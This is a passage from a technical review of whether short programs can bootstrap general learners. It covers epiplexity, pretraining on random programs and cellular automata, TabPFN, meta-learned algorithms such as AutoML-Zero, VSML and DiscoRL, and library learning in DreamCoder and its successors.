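Nobody can search all programs for *P*\*, so Finzi and colleagues estimate it by training neural networks of different sizes. The simpler method adds up the gap between the network's loss (its prediction error in bits) and its final loss over the course of training. If the loss falls steadily from 5 bits per token to 3 over the first 1,000 tokens (units of data) and then stays there, the estimate is ½ × 2 × 1,000 = 1,000 bits. A more rigorous method trains a second network on the first one's output and adds up how much their predictions differ at each step. Its estimates are usually several times smaller but rank datasets in a similar order.

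One experiment used elementary cellular automata. Each is a row of cells that are either 0 or 1, and a cell's next value depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours. There are only 256 rules, so specifying one takes eight bits. Given a row of 64 cells, the networks had to predict its values 48 steps later.

- Rule 15 produces a repeating pattern. The networks learned it almost at once, so it had little epiplexity and little entropy.
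- Rule 30 produces apparent chaos. The networks made no progress, so it had high entropy and almost no epiplexity.
- Rule 54 produces moving patterns that interact. The networks kept improving as they got more computing power, and it had high epiplexity and moderate entropy.

All three generators are equally short and take the same number of steps, so neither length nor running time determines how much can be learned from a program's output.

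In another test, one kind of network predicted rule 54's state 64 steps ahead directly, while another first wrote out every fourth state along the way. With little computing power, the first kind did better, and epiplexity rose as computing power increased. Beyond a certain point, the second kind suddenly did better and epiplexity fell sharply, probably because the network had learned to simulate the simple rule. At least in this case, the additional structure substituted for computing time.

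A learner may also need a method that the generator never uses. In one experiment, the generator drew random probabilities for which of eight symbols follows which, and used them to produce a sequence of 512 symbols. The network received the sequence but only some of the probabilities. It learned to estimate the missing ones from the sequence as it went along, which the generator never does. Epiplexity was higher when the network received some of the probabilities than when it received all or none.

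The order of the data also matters. Finzi and colleagues trained networks on records of chess games with the final position either before or after the moves. Putting the position first made the moves harder to predict but raised epiplexity. After further training on 50,000 examples, both kinds of network solved chess puzzles equally well, but the position-first networks were significantly better at judging which side was ahead.

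Their formula and published constants give a rough estimate of how much structure a short generator would have to replace. For a trillion tokens of text and unlimited computing power, the epiplexity is about 9 × 10¹⁰ bits, or 11 gigabytes. For the same number of tokens from 32 × 32-pixel images, it is about 5 × 10⁹ bits. Both figures are probably several times too high because they use the simpler method.

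High epiplexity doesn't guarantee that what a network learns will be useful elsewhere. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) adds that the epiplexity of generated data can fall sharply if the learner already has the generator's code. A bootstrapping system has its own code, so it benefits from learning shortcuts only when running that code would take too long.

### Networks trained on random programs

The most direct test is to train a network on the output of random programs and see what else it can do. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this in *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024). They proved that a network with enough capacity, trained perfectly on unlimited data of this kind, would approach Solomonoff's predictor as the limits on the programs' length and running time were relaxed.

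The experiment used random programs in a universal language with seven instructions. Each program ran for 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells and could output up to 256 symbols. Five kinds of network, in three sizes each, trained on about 64 million of these outputs to predict the next symbol. Larger networks generally did better, and all of them beat a loose estimate based on the length of the program that produced each output. In a separate test on simpler random sources, a large transformer matched the best possible predictor, which is known for those sources. But transformers did poorly on sequences four times longer than those in training.

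Transfer to other tasks was weaker. On 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings, transformers trained only on random programs were slightly more accurate than random guessing. This is some evidence of general learning, but that baseline is very low. Grau-Moya and colleagues acknowledge that random programs don't necessarily resemble the tasks people care about. They also proved that making useful programs more likely preserves universality, as long as every program keeps some chance of being generated. In their programming language, choosing instructions this way produced 137 times as many interesting programs.

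Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, show how much the theoretical guarantee depends on perfect training. Suppose a network's total log loss, averaged over the training sources, is η bits higher than the ideal predictor's. Its additional squared error, averaged in the same way, is then at most proportional to η. But on a single source of complexity *K*, the additional error can be as large as η · 2ᴷ, up to a constant factor. With η = 0.001 and *K* = 30, that is about a million, while the ideal predictor's total error on the same source is only in the tens. This can happen when a source begins in a way the network almost never saw in training. The network can then predict badly for a long time with almost no effect on its average error. Learning from random programs could therefore produce a network that looks nearly universal on average but fails on the particular complex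 task someone needs.

Li and Teng also proved that the risk is smaller if the training data resemble the intended tasks. If no source is more than *C* times as common in use as in training, the bound on the error is proportional to log *C* + *C*η. This is a reason to design generators for particular uses, although doing so puts more human knowledge into the seed.

Bloem's *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (2025) starts with random noise, passes it through a random program, and feeds the output to another random program. He proved that, under carefully controlled conditions, each repetition brings the data closer to Solomonoff's distribution, though the data may never reach it. In his experiments, networks trained on such data could pick up patterns in unfamiliar datasets, and they learned faster when he trained them further on real data.

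### Cellular automata before text

Another test is whether generated data can improve a language model. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) generated data with cellular automata whose update rules are neural networks. They trained models of 400 million to 3 billion parameters on 164 million tokens of this data, and then on ordinary text. This improved the models' predictions of text by up to 6% and let them learn up to 1.6 times faster. Starting with the automata data also worked better than starting with 1.6 billion tokens of high-quality text.

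The automata data contained no words, so the skill that helped must have been a general one, such as tracking patterns over long distances. But the models still learned language from text. At the usual ratio of about twenty tokens per parameter, the smallest model would have seen eight billion tokens of text, and the automata would have supplied about 2% of its training data.

*Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) questions whether gains of this kind are real. Experimenters usually add generated data before the text and leave the settings for training on text unchanged. When the critics removed one element of the standard recipe, models trained only on text improved enough to match those trained on generated data first. Even when text was scarce, repeating it helped more than any generated dataset they tested. What the models learned from generated data also faded once training on text began.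 The critics conclude that using all the generated data at the start is a poor method, but not that the data are useless. Lee and colleagues' result would be more convincing if the advantage held against a text-only model with equally well-chosen settings.

### Synthetic tables and real ones

The best result so far comes from TabPFN, a transformer that makes predictions from tables. For instance, given a table of patients that records who has a disease, it predicts which new patients have it. It processes the whole table at once and makes its predictions without changing its weights. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025) describe its second version in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*.

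TabPFN was trained on about 130 million synthetic tables and no real ones. To make each table, a program draws a random network of causes and effects, feeds in random numbers, and passes them along the links through random functions, such as small neural networks and decision trees. Some points in the network become the table's columns, and one becomes the column to predict. TabPFN is given that column's values for some rows and learns to predict them for the rest.

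Hollmann and colleagues tested TabPFN, a model trained on synthetic tables, on real tables with up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns. In classification, it did better in 2.8 seconds than a combination of the strongest existing methods did after four hours of tuning. The code that generates the synthetic tables is tiny compared with the data it produces, so a short program did train a model that works on real problems it had never seen.

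However, TabPFN handles only one kind of task. People chose the generator's causal networks and functions because they seemed likely to produce patterns like those in real tables. Further training on real tables has since improved TabPFN, so the generator must miss some of those patterns. TabPFN also has no information about what the columns mean, so it cannot use the fact that smoking causes lung disease unless the table shows it.

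### The missing measurement

TabPFN and the cellular-automaton experiments show that a short program can produce a learner more capable than itself. It is still unclear how general such a learner can become, because training on data from the broadest generators has so far transferred only weakly, and the best results come from a narrow generator.

A better test would fix the generator before anyone chose the final tasks, and count the length of both the generator and the training code. Researchers would then increase only the computation, for example from a billion generated tokens to a trillion, and test the learner on text, images, tables and games. For comparison, they would train an equally well-tuned learner on real data with the same amount of computation, and give both learners the same number of examples of each new task.

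If the first learner kept needing fewer examples as computation grew, a short program would be turning computing time into general learning ability. If its improvement levelled off while the learner trained on real data kept improving, the short program would lack information that it has to get from the world. Epiplexity alone cannot distinguish these cases, because it counts both useful and useless structure.

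## Whether discovered learning algorithms work beyond the tasks they were found on

TabPFN learned from generated tables how to learn from real ones. Meta-learning researchers have tested for similar transfer in learning algorithms for images, games and neural-network training. An outer loop finds an algorithm on one set of tasks, then the researchers freeze the algorithm and have new learners use it on other tasks. An outer loop that found an algorithm as general as backpropagation would have done much of what bootstrapping requires.

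### Learners written as code and learners stored as weights

The outer loop can represent the learning algorithms it compares as symbolic code, a list of instructions like those a programmer would write. Changing an addition to a multiplication can ruin such a program, and there are no intermediate steps between the two operations, so the outer loop can't calculate which change would help. It therefore relies on mutation and selection, as in genetic programming.

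The algorithm can also be stored in the weights of a neural network that reads a learner's data and errors and outputs the changes the learner should make. Weights can change by tiny amounts, so the outer loop can calculate how the learner's final error depends on each of them. In the one-parameter model from the first section, suppose the update rule adds ω × error × *x* to *w*, and the outer loop has to choose ω. If the true slope is *s* and the examples are at *x* = 1, each step multiplies the distance between *w* and *s* by 1 − ω. Starting from *w* = 0, the squared distance after *T* steps is

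*s*²(1 − ω)²ᵀ

Its derivative with respect to ω is −2*Ts*²(1 − ω)²ᵀ⁻¹. This is negative whenever ω is below 1, so the outer loop raises ω towards 1, where the learner finds the slope in a single step.

Long inner loops can make this method unreliable. With examples at *x* = 3, each step multiplies the distance by 1 − 9ω, which is −3.5 when ω is 0.5. After 20 steps, the squared distance has grown by a factor of about 6 × 10²¹. The derivative is about a hundred times larger than that, too large to help decide how far to move ω. Researchers therefore often differentiate through only a short part of the learner's training, or use evolutionary methods that need no derivatives. An algorithm chosen for its effect over short periods of training may not work well over long ones.

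### AutoML-Zero

*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020), the best-known search over symbolic code, aimed to evolve complete learning algorithms from school mathematics. Each program has three parts. Setup fills the memory with starting values, Predict turns an example into an answer, and Learn runs after the correct answer arrives and can change the memory. The instructions come from a list of 65 operations, which includes arithmetic, trigonometry, random numbers and operations on vectors and matrices, but no derivatives.

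The main experiments started with empty programs. In each cycle the system removed the oldest program, took ten at random and copied the best of them, usually with a mutation. A mutation could add or remove an instruction, change one of its arguments, or replace a whole part of the program with random instructions. Each processor core checked 2,000 to 10,000 programs a second, so the 10,000 processes would have checked roughly 10¹³ programs in their five days. Many of those were duplicates, which the system recognised from a few predictions and did not train again.

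Even when the task was to fit a linear relationship and the instruction list was cut down to what was needed, only about one random program in 10⁷ did better than a hand-written learner. Evolution was five times as efficient as random search on that problem. On nonlinear problems, random search found no such programs.

Real and colleagues tested whether evolution could find backpropagation on tasks generated by small neural networks with random weights. When the search used a single task, the winning program contained that network's weights. When it used 100 tasks, no fixed set of weights could solve them all, and evolution produced code that learns the weights by backpropagation. This is a clear case of varied tasks forcing a search to find a learning algorithm instead of the solution to one task. But for this experiment Real and colleagues had allowed only the instructions that a two-layer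 network trained by gradient descent needs, and had fixed the length of each part of the program.

When the instruction list was much longer and the task was to tell pairs of image categories apart, evolution found a less familiar algorithm. The best program adds noise to its input, multiplies inputs by one another, scales every gradient to the same length, and predicts with the sum of all the weights it has had so far. On new datasets, it beat both a linear learner and a two-layer neural network.

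| Dataset (two categories at a time) | Linear learner | Two-layer network | Evolved program |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 77.7% | 82.2% | 84.1% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 59.6% | 85.1% | 88.1% |
| ImageNet, reduced in size | 76.4% | 78.4% | 80.8% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 97.9% | 98.2% | 98.6% |

The evolved program did not transfer entirely by itself. Real and colleagues retuned its constants for full-sized images, though they gave the hand-designed learners the same amount of computation. Some other evolved programs failed on new data because they set their learning rate using an unrelated quantity, such as the length of a vector, that happened to have a suitable value during the search. To fix this, someone had to find the line responsible and replace it with an adjustable constant.

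People also wrote the training loop, divided each program into three parts and required it to process one example at a time. Programs had no loops of their own, so evolution had to discover each layer of a network separately. Evolution could not have found convolution or batch normalisation, two techniques that modern image networks relied on.

The same search produces different algorithms under different conditions. In runs that started from a working neural network and had 80 training examples, 8 of 30 produced a way of adding noise, while none did with 800 examples. When training time was short, all 30 runs produced a learning rate that falls over time, compared with 3 of 30 when it was long. Evolution adapted the algorithms to the amount of data and time in the search, which is useful only if later tasks are similar in those respects.

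Searching with larger building blocks takes much less computation. Alet, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-Learning Curiosity Algorithms*, looked for programs that give an agent extra rewards for exploring. A program could combine up to seven modules, including neural networks that already learn by gradient descent. The modules adapt to the task, so the same program uses an image network if the agent sees pictures and an ordinary one if it receives a list of numbers. The search covered tens of thousands of programs instead of trillions. It found two new algorithms that matched or beat published ones on tasks as different as navigating a grid and controlling simulated walking and hopping robots. But a search like this can't discover a replacement for gradient descent, because gradient descent is built into its modules.

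### One rule for every connection

A recurrent network can store a learning algorithm in its weights and use its activations to remember what it has learned. With *N* neurons, it has *N* activations but about *N*² weights, so it has far more room to store solutions to its training tasks than to learn new ones.

*Meta Learning Backpropagation And Improving It* (Kirsch and Schmidhuber, 2020) describes a method called variable shared meta-learning (VSML), which replaces every weight of an ordinary network with a tiny LSTM, a kind of recurrent network with a memory. The LSTMs share about 2,400 parameters, which contain the learning algorithm. Each LSTM has its own memory, and together these memories hold about 257,200 numbers. The LSTMs pass messages forwards from the input and backwards from the error at the output. Because the same small rule has to work at every connection, it has little room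 to store the answers to particular tasks.

In one experiment, Kirsch and Schmidhuber trained the shared parameters to imitate backpropagation. Each LSTM had to store a weight and a bias, compute the usual output from them, and change them as backpropagation would. After training on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the system could also learn to classify the clothing in Fashion MNIST just by running. This shows that such a rule can express backpropagation, but the training required backpropagation as the example to copy.

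They also started from random parameters and trained them only to reduce prediction errors over a whole run. The resulting algorithms often learned faster than gradient descent when examples arrived one at a time, and they again worked on Fashion MNIST after meta-training on MNIST. This is better evidence of discovery, although people still chose how the LSTMs were connected and the system received the gradient of the error at its outputs.

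### When memorising turns into learning

VSML's generality depends partly on a structure that people designed. *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, by Kirsch et al., tests whether enough training tasks can replace that structure. The paper uses an ordinary transformer, which receives a series of labelled examples and must predict the next example's label without changing its weights.

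They made the tasks by scrambling MNIST. Each task multiplies every image by its own random matrix and shuffles the labels, so that all the threes might look like one kind of static and carry the label 7. The transformer's behaviour depended on how many such tasks it had trained on:

- With few tasks, it memorised them all, so seeing more examples of a task did not improve its predictions.
- With more tasks, it used the examples to recognise which training task it was facing, but improved only on tasks it had already seen.
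- With at least 8,192 tasks, and a large enough model, it also improved on new scramblings and on Fashion MNIST.

The table gives accuracy after 99 examples for learners meta-trained on scrambled MNIST, and for plain gradient descent, which needs no meta-training. Guessing would score about 10%.

| Learner | MNIST | Fashion MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 70% | 51% | 15% | 10% |
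| Ordinary LSTM | 25% | 28% | 12% | 11% |
| Transformer | 74% | 62% | 19% | 15% |
| VSML | 79% | 68% | 24% | 17% |

The transformer beat gradient descent on all four datasets without VSML's built-in weight sharing, so training on a variety of tasks can replace some of the human design. VSML still did better than the transformer on all four. The ordinary LSTM did badly because it had too little memory. Kirsch and his co-authors found that the amount of memory limited what a learner could do more than the number of weights did.

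All the tasks were altered versions of one problem, built from a single dataset, so 8,192 tasks is not a general threshold for learning to learn. None of the learners made much progress on CIFAR-10 or SVHN from so few examples.

### Removing the outer optimiser

People also wrote the outer loop in all these experiments. Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2022) tried to do without one in *Eliminating Meta Optimization Through Self-Referential Meta Learning*. Their network's weight matrix turns each input into an action and instructions for changing the matrix, including the part that produces the instructions. Since *N* activations cannot specify *N*² weights one by one, the network multiplies each number in one short list by each number in another to get a change for every weight.

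The process begins with a random network that changes itself as it runs. After a while, the system adds the resulting version to a pool and picks another version to run, choosing those with higher average rewards more often. Kirsch and Schmidhuber call this fitness monotonic execution. It explores many histories of self-modification at once, unlike the success-story algorithm described earlier, which kept only one.

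The self-modifying networks were tested on three small tasks. In the simplest, one lever gave a reward and another did not, and the networks learned to choose the right lever after about 40 self-modifications. Hill climbing, which makes random changes and keeps the best result, did equally well. In balancing a pole on a cart, the networks improved faster than hill climbing and eventually kept the pole up for about 100 steps. This suggests that selection had also favoured networks that were good at changing themselves, which would be a small case of compounding. When the rewarded lever switched at random times, networks that received their reward as an input learned to switch too.

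None of this tests whether the result can learn an unrelated task. Kirsch and Schmidhuber also leave open whether their selection rule is really a very simple outer optimiser. They proved that a large enough network with ordinary memory can simulate any network that rewrites its own weights. Self-modification therefore doesn't let a network learn anything it otherwise couldn't. Its advantage is that no separate optimiser has to set weights the network cannot change.

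### DiscoRL

Google DeepMind ran the largest test so far in reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020) had found a learning rule using only toy environments, and agents using it achieved non-trivial scores on Atari video games. For DiscoRL, published in *Nature*, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) searched for a rule on the complex games themselves.

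A conventional rule tells an agent what to predict, such as the total reward that will follow an action. DiscoRL leaves some of this to the search. In a situation *s*, the agent outputs:

- π(*s*), the probability of taking each action;
- *y*(*s*), a list of predictions about the situation, with no meaning assigned in advance;
- *z*(*s*, *a*), a similar list for each possible action *a*;
- *q*(*s*, *a*), the expected value of each action;
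- *p*(*s*, *a*), an auxiliary prediction of the agent's own policy.

The learning rule is a separate network, called the meta-network. It reads a short stretch of the agent's outputs and rewards, working backwards from the latest step, and produces targets π̂, *ŷ* and *ẑ*. The agent then adjusts its weights θ to reduce

*D*(π̂, π) + *D*(*ŷ*, *y*) + *D*(*ẑ*, *z*) + auxiliary terms for *q* and *p*

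where *D* measures how far an output is from its target. The meta-network's own weights, η, start out random, so at first it sets meaningless targets. Many agents play different games at once while sharing the same rule. If *J* is the reward an agent goes on to collect, the outer loop improves the rule using

∂*J*/∂η ≈ average of (∂θ/∂η)(∂*J*/∂θ)

The first factor is how a change in the rule would have changed the agent, and the second is how a change in the agent affects its reward. The calculation covers a limited window of the agent's updates.

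Oh and colleagues found two rules this way. They discovered Disco57 on 57 Atari games, using 1,024 of Google's TPUv3 processor cores for 64 hours. For Disco103, they added ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, and DMLab-30, a set of tasks in three-dimensional worlds, and used 2,048 cores for 60 hours. Agents then learned each game from scratch with the rule held fixed. The table combines their account with details from *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026).

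| Benchmark | Disco57 | Disco103 |
|---|---|---|
| Atari | used in discovery; beat published hand-designed rules | used in discovery; about the same |
| ProcGen | unseen; beat published methods | used in discovery; better than Disco57 |
| Crafter (a survival game) | unseen; competitive | unseen; human level |
| NetHack (a dungeon game) | unseen; third on the leaderboard of a 2021 competition | unseen; better than Disco57 |
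| Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle) | unseen; weaker than Disco103 | unseen; close to MuZero, an earlier DeepMind system |

On Atari, Disco57 reached an interquartile mean of 13.86, the average of the middle half of its game scores on a scale where 1 is roughly human level. But the search that discovered Disco57 used the same games, so the results on ProcGen, Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban are better evidence of generality. The discovered rules also worked for agents with far more parameters and training data than the agents used in discovery.

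Oh and colleagues report that the rule improves with more environments, more varied and complex environments, and more experience overall. Disco103 had all of these advantages over Disco57, so comparing them doesn't show how much each advantage contributed.

In the rule the search found, the unlabelled predictions tend to spike before large rewards and contain information about how uncertain the agent's future choices will be. The rule also uses later predictions to set targets for earlier ones. People had invented this method, called bootstrapping in reinforcement learning, decades before.

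DiscoRL is the strongest evidence that an outer loop can find a learning algorithm that beats human designs on unseen tasks. *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* points out that people still designed the agent's architecture, the auxiliary predictions, the form of the update and the outer loop. They also designed the games. The best results are all on game-like tasks with a fixed set of actions, and nobody has shown that the same rule works as well for controlling a robot.

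### DiscoRL with simpler games and smaller agents

A short seed program can't contain 103 video games, but it could generate simple ones. In *GREMLIN*, Gaspard (2026) used DiscoRL's method with games made from random neural networks. In each game, one of four actions moves a point through a 32-dimensional space. Half of the reward depends on choosing the same action as a hidden random strategy, and half on where the point ends up. Gaspard kept only games in which a standard learning method could beat simple strategies, such as always repeating one action, and trained a learning rule on 16 of them.

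On the three groups of training games, fresh agents using this rule closed 88% to 98% of the gap between random play and DQN, a well-known algorithm designed by people. On four more generated games that had passed the same filter, they closed 96%. The table shows average scores on six games designed by people, where higher is better.

| Game | Untrained rule | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
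| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

GREMLIN did better than the untrained rule on every game, so what it learned in random worlds was useful elsewhere. But on these games it closed only 19% to 65% of the gap between the untrained rule and DQN. Results on Space Invaders also varied widely, with three agents scoring above 270 and two below 35. Gaspard had the resources for only one discovery run, with about 225 million steps of experience, whereas Disco57 needed about 34 billion to reach its best rule. The weaker transfer could come from too little training, too narrow a range of games, or both.

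More surprisingly, Disco103 lost to DQN on four of the six games, including Breakout and Space Invaders, which were among the games used to discover it. Gaspard's agents were small networks that read the console's memory instead of the screen, and they trained for 4 million steps. Oh and colleagues had trained large networks on screen images for 200 million steps. A learning rule that does well on a game with one kind of agent can therefore do badly on the same game with another.

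Disco103 was also discovered with agents that learn alone. When two agents learn together, each one changes the other's environment as it learns. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (Luo and Li, 2026) compared Disco103 with MAPPO, a hand-designed method for teams. In a short navigation task, a team with a Disco103 agent improved its score by 1.07. But when the trained agent was paired with the untrained version of its partner, the score was 0.12 lower than before training. The agent had not become better at the task by itself, so the team's improvement depended on what the partner had learned.

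With eight times as much training, the learned rule Disco103 overtook MAPPO in the cooking game Overcooked, both with its own partner and with unfamiliar ones. MAPPO scored 18.5 with the partner it had trained with but only 3.0 with unfamiliar partners, where Disco103 scored 10.0. A learned rule can therefore carry over to a setting its designers never used, but a short test may be misleading about how well it works there.

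### Learned optimisers

Most neural networks are trained with optimisers that people designed, such as Adam, which turn gradients into changes to the weights. A learned optimiser does the same job with a small neural network. In 2022 Luke Metz and colleagues at Google released VeLO, the largest attempt to make one that works on everything. They meta-trained it on many varied tasks for about 4,000 TPU-months, and it needed no tuning on similar new tasks. It struggled with models above about 500 million parameters and runs longer than about 200,000 steps. In *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023), Rezk and colleagues tested it on a standard set of training problems. They found that one of its settings did need tuning, and that it was neither faster than its competitors nor consistently better.

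Later work has needed far less computation. In *μLO* (2024), Thérien and colleagues built in a known formula for how updates should change with a network's width. After about 100 GPU-hours of meta-training, their optimiser could handle much wider networks and runs 25 times longer than those it had trained on. In *Celo* (2025), Moudgil and colleagues reported that an optimiser with 24 GPU-hours of meta-training beat tuned hand-designed ones on a varied set of unfamiliar tasks. VeLO used 4,000 TPU-months, or nearly three million hours, so human improvements to the design cut the computation by a factor of roughly 100,000 between VeLO and Celo, though the chips are not directly comparable.

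OPEN, a learned optimiser for reinforcement learning, also takes into account how far training has progressed and whether the network is losing its ability to learn. Luo and Li replaced Adam with OPEN in MAPPO and changed nothing else. In one experiment, simulated robots flew in a flock, and the learner's partner trained either on their shared experience or in a separate copy of the task. Training the partner separately barely changed the final score with Adam, but lowered it by 0.17 to 0.24 with OPEN and by 0.70 with Disco103, in which even more of the learning rule comes from a search. This pattern would be expected if searches fit a rule to the conditions they run in, but with only three methods and one task it may be a coincidence.

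### What makes a discovered rule general

More varied tasks help in nearly every study. AutoML-Zero found backpropagation with 100 tasks but only a memorised answer with one, the transformers needed thousands of scramblings, and Disco103 did better than Disco57 on unseen games. More computation helps less consistently. It clearly improved DiscoRL, but VeLO used an enormous amount and still did not work well far beyond the model sizes and run lengths in its training.

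A learning rule's inputs may also affect whether it works on new tasks. VSML's rule receives only the messages at one connection, and DiscoRL's receives an agent's outputs and rewards but not the screen. Neither rule can easily store the solution to a particular game or dataset, so these restrictions favour methods that work on many. Such restrictions take few bits to write down, so they would fit into a short seed program, but so far people have had to work out which ones to use. Restrictions that are too tight also rule out good algorithms, as AutoML-Zero's lack of loops did.

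These comparisons are rough because the studies differ in almost everything else. In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) complained of a severe lack of direct comparisons between methods.

Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning* that earlier benchmarks usually score a discovered algorithm on the same datasets it was developed on. Their system, DiscoGen, makes better tests possible. It generates tasks for AI agents that write learning algorithms. A task might ask an agent for a new loss function, let it experiment on two simulated environments, and then test the result on two others that the agent knows nothing about. DiscoGen creates the test code only after the agent has finished.

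The number of possible tasks is very large. If an algorithm has *m* replaceable components and there are *d* datasets, there are

(2ᵐ − 1)(3ᵈ − 2ᵈ⁺¹ + 1)

ways to choose at least one component to replace and to mark every dataset as known, hidden or unused, with at least one known and one hidden. Six components and four datasets already give 63 × 50 = 3,150 tasks, and further options multiply this number.

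In experiments by Goldie and colleagues, algorithms often did worse on the hidden datasets than on the known ones. The researchers also tuned an agent's instructions on different numbers of tasks. Instructions tuned on more tasks led to better algorithms, even in areas of machine learning left out of the tuning. This fits the results on task variety, although here the variety improved the system that discovers algorithms, not a single algorithm.

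DiscoGen's hidden datasets come from the same area as the known ones. A decisive test of general-purpose learning would hold out whole areas. Researchers could discover separate sets of learning rules on 4, 16 and 64 families of tasks, using the same total computation for each set. They would then freeze the rules and test them on families with different inputs, actions and goals, such as robot control or language, with networks ten times larger and runs ten times longer than any used in discovery. The baseline would be the best hand-designed algorithms, tuned equally carefully. If the rules from 64 families beat the baseline and the rules from 4 did not, this would indicate that discovery on more varied tasks produces a general learner. So far, no discovered algorithm has passed a test this broad.

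## Whether programs learned on early problems make later problems easier

Program synthesis, the automatic construction of programs from examples or a specification, offers another way to reuse experience from earlier problems. In library learning, a system keeps the programs that worked and builds later ones from them. OOPS did this once, when its solver for strings of ones and twos helped it find a program for the Towers of Hanoi, but a bootstrapping system would have to do it repeatedly.

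### What a better language saves

By the invariance theorem, a Python program can be turned into an assembler program by adding an interpreter of fixed length. McAllester points out that assembler should therefore be about as good as Python for learning, yet Python is clearly better in practice, presumably because programs are easier to search for in Python. Programmers can also build each language on top of a simpler one, which keeps every interpreter small.

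A single library function can act as a small layer of language. Suppose a language encodes each instruction in four bits, which allows 16 equally likely instructions, and uses only 15, leaving room for one new function. A program of 15 instructions is 60 bits long. If the new function does the work of ten of those instructions, the program shrinks to six instructions, or 24 bits. At a million programs a second, trying all 2⁶⁰ programs of 60 bits would take about 36,500 years, while trying all 2²⁴ programs of 24 bits would take about 17 seconds. The search is shorter by a factor of 2³⁶, or about 69 billion.

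The function's definition still takes 40 bits, so the function and the short program together are slightly longer than the original. As in Schmidhuber's example of fifty tasks in a row, finding them separately reduces the search time. If an earlier task needed only those ten instructions, a search could find them in about 13 days and the rest of the later program in 17 seconds.

A larger library can also slow the search, because it adds options at every step. If the library grows from 16 instructions to 32, each instruction takes five bits instead of four. A 15-instruction program that uses none of the new functions then grows from 60 bits to 75, and finding it takes about 33,000 times as long. The larger library speeds up the search only if it cuts the program to fewer than 12 instructions. *DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020) gives the general rule that search effort is roughly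 *bᵈ*, where *b* is the number of likely functions at each step, which a library increases, and *d* is the length of the program, which it reduces.

### DreamCoder

DreamCoder, which is now part of the field's history, tackled both numbers at once. Earlier program synthesis had usually relied on a language that people designed for one kind of problem. DreamCoder started with a general language and extended it by repeating three steps:

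1. It tries to solve a set of tasks, each described by a few examples. A neural network estimates which functions each task is likely to need, and the search tries the most probable programs first. DreamCoder keeps up to five solutions per task.
2. It rewrites the solutions in equivalent forms to expose the pieces they share. It then adds pieces to the library as long as this reduces the length of the library plus the total length of the rewritten solutions.
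3. It trains the network to predict solutions from tasks. Half of the training data comes from tasks it has already solved. For the other half, it runs random programs built from the library to create new tasks, and solves those.

The second step reduces *d* and the third reduces *b*. In one case, DreamCoder had a program that doubled every number in a list and another that subtracted one from every number. Rewriting them exposed a common piece, which programmers call *map*, that applies an operation to every item in a list. There were about 10¹⁴ ways to rewrite the programs, but a compact data structure let DreamCoder search them in minutes.

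DreamCoder's program for sorting a list builds on functions it learned earlier. It first learned to filter a list, used that to find the largest number, and used that in turn to find the *n*-th largest. With these functions, the sorting program has five function calls, and the search found it in under ten minutes. Written in the original language, the same program has 32 calls, and brute-force search would have taken more than 10⁷² years to find it.

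Ellis and colleagues tested DreamCoder in eight domains: processing lists, editing text, drawing pictures, building towers from blocks, describing text patterns such as phone numbers, fitting curves, finding physical laws and writing recursive programs. It solved 3.7% of 108 text-editing problems from a competition before learning and 79.6% afterwards, with ten minutes for each problem. It solved 84.3% under the competition's more generous limits, compared with 82.4% for the best entrant. It also learned 93% of 60 physical laws and mathematical identities from numerical data, after developing the basics of vector algebra.

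Removing either the library or the network made DreamCoder worse. In drawing and tower building, the full system solved nearly all the held-out tasks, while no alternative solved more than 60%. The full system also did better than versions that stored whole solutions without looking for shared pieces. This is good evidence that general functions, not just a record of past answers, made the later tasks easier.

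In the most ambitious experiment, DreamCoder started with a few basic instructions from the 1959 version of the language Lisp, including one that makes recursion possible. After about five days on 64 processors, it had solved all 20 of its introductory programming exercises. Its library contained most of the standard tools of functional programming, all built from two general functions, one that reduces a list to a single result and one that builds a list from a starting value. The result was a much better programming language than the one it started with, and each layer had helped with the next. But people had chosen the exercises, and the experiment tested DreamCoder only on the ones it had practised.

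*A Compute-Matched Re-Evaluation of TroVE on MATH* (Sesterhenn, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues, 2025) describes the systems that followed. Stitch found pieces that programs shared without listing every possible rewriting, and babble could merge pieces that looked different but did the same thing. LILO added a language model to propose programs, and ReGAL used one to reorganise ordinary Python code. But a model trained on enough code already has a large library in its weights, and in 2024 Wen-Ding Li and Kevin Ellis, DreamCoder's first author, found that a fine-tuned language model did significantly better than LILO and ReGAL just by making many attempts.

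### Libraries that went unused

Other researchers asked language models to write their own libraries while solving mathematics problems, and reported higher scores. *Library Learning Doesn't* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2024) checked whether two of these systems reused what they had stored.

LEGO-Prover, which writes proofs that a computer can check, learned more than 20,000 lemmas, or small theorems meant for use in larger proofs. Only 1,233 of them were supplied for the successful proofs, and exactly one appeared word for word in two proofs. TroVE, which writes Python functions, successfully reused functions three times in 3,201 questions. It reused a test for prime numbers twice and a test for perfect squares once. When Berlot-Attwell and colleagues prevented TroVE from using its library of functions, it did better on three of the four subjects they tested.

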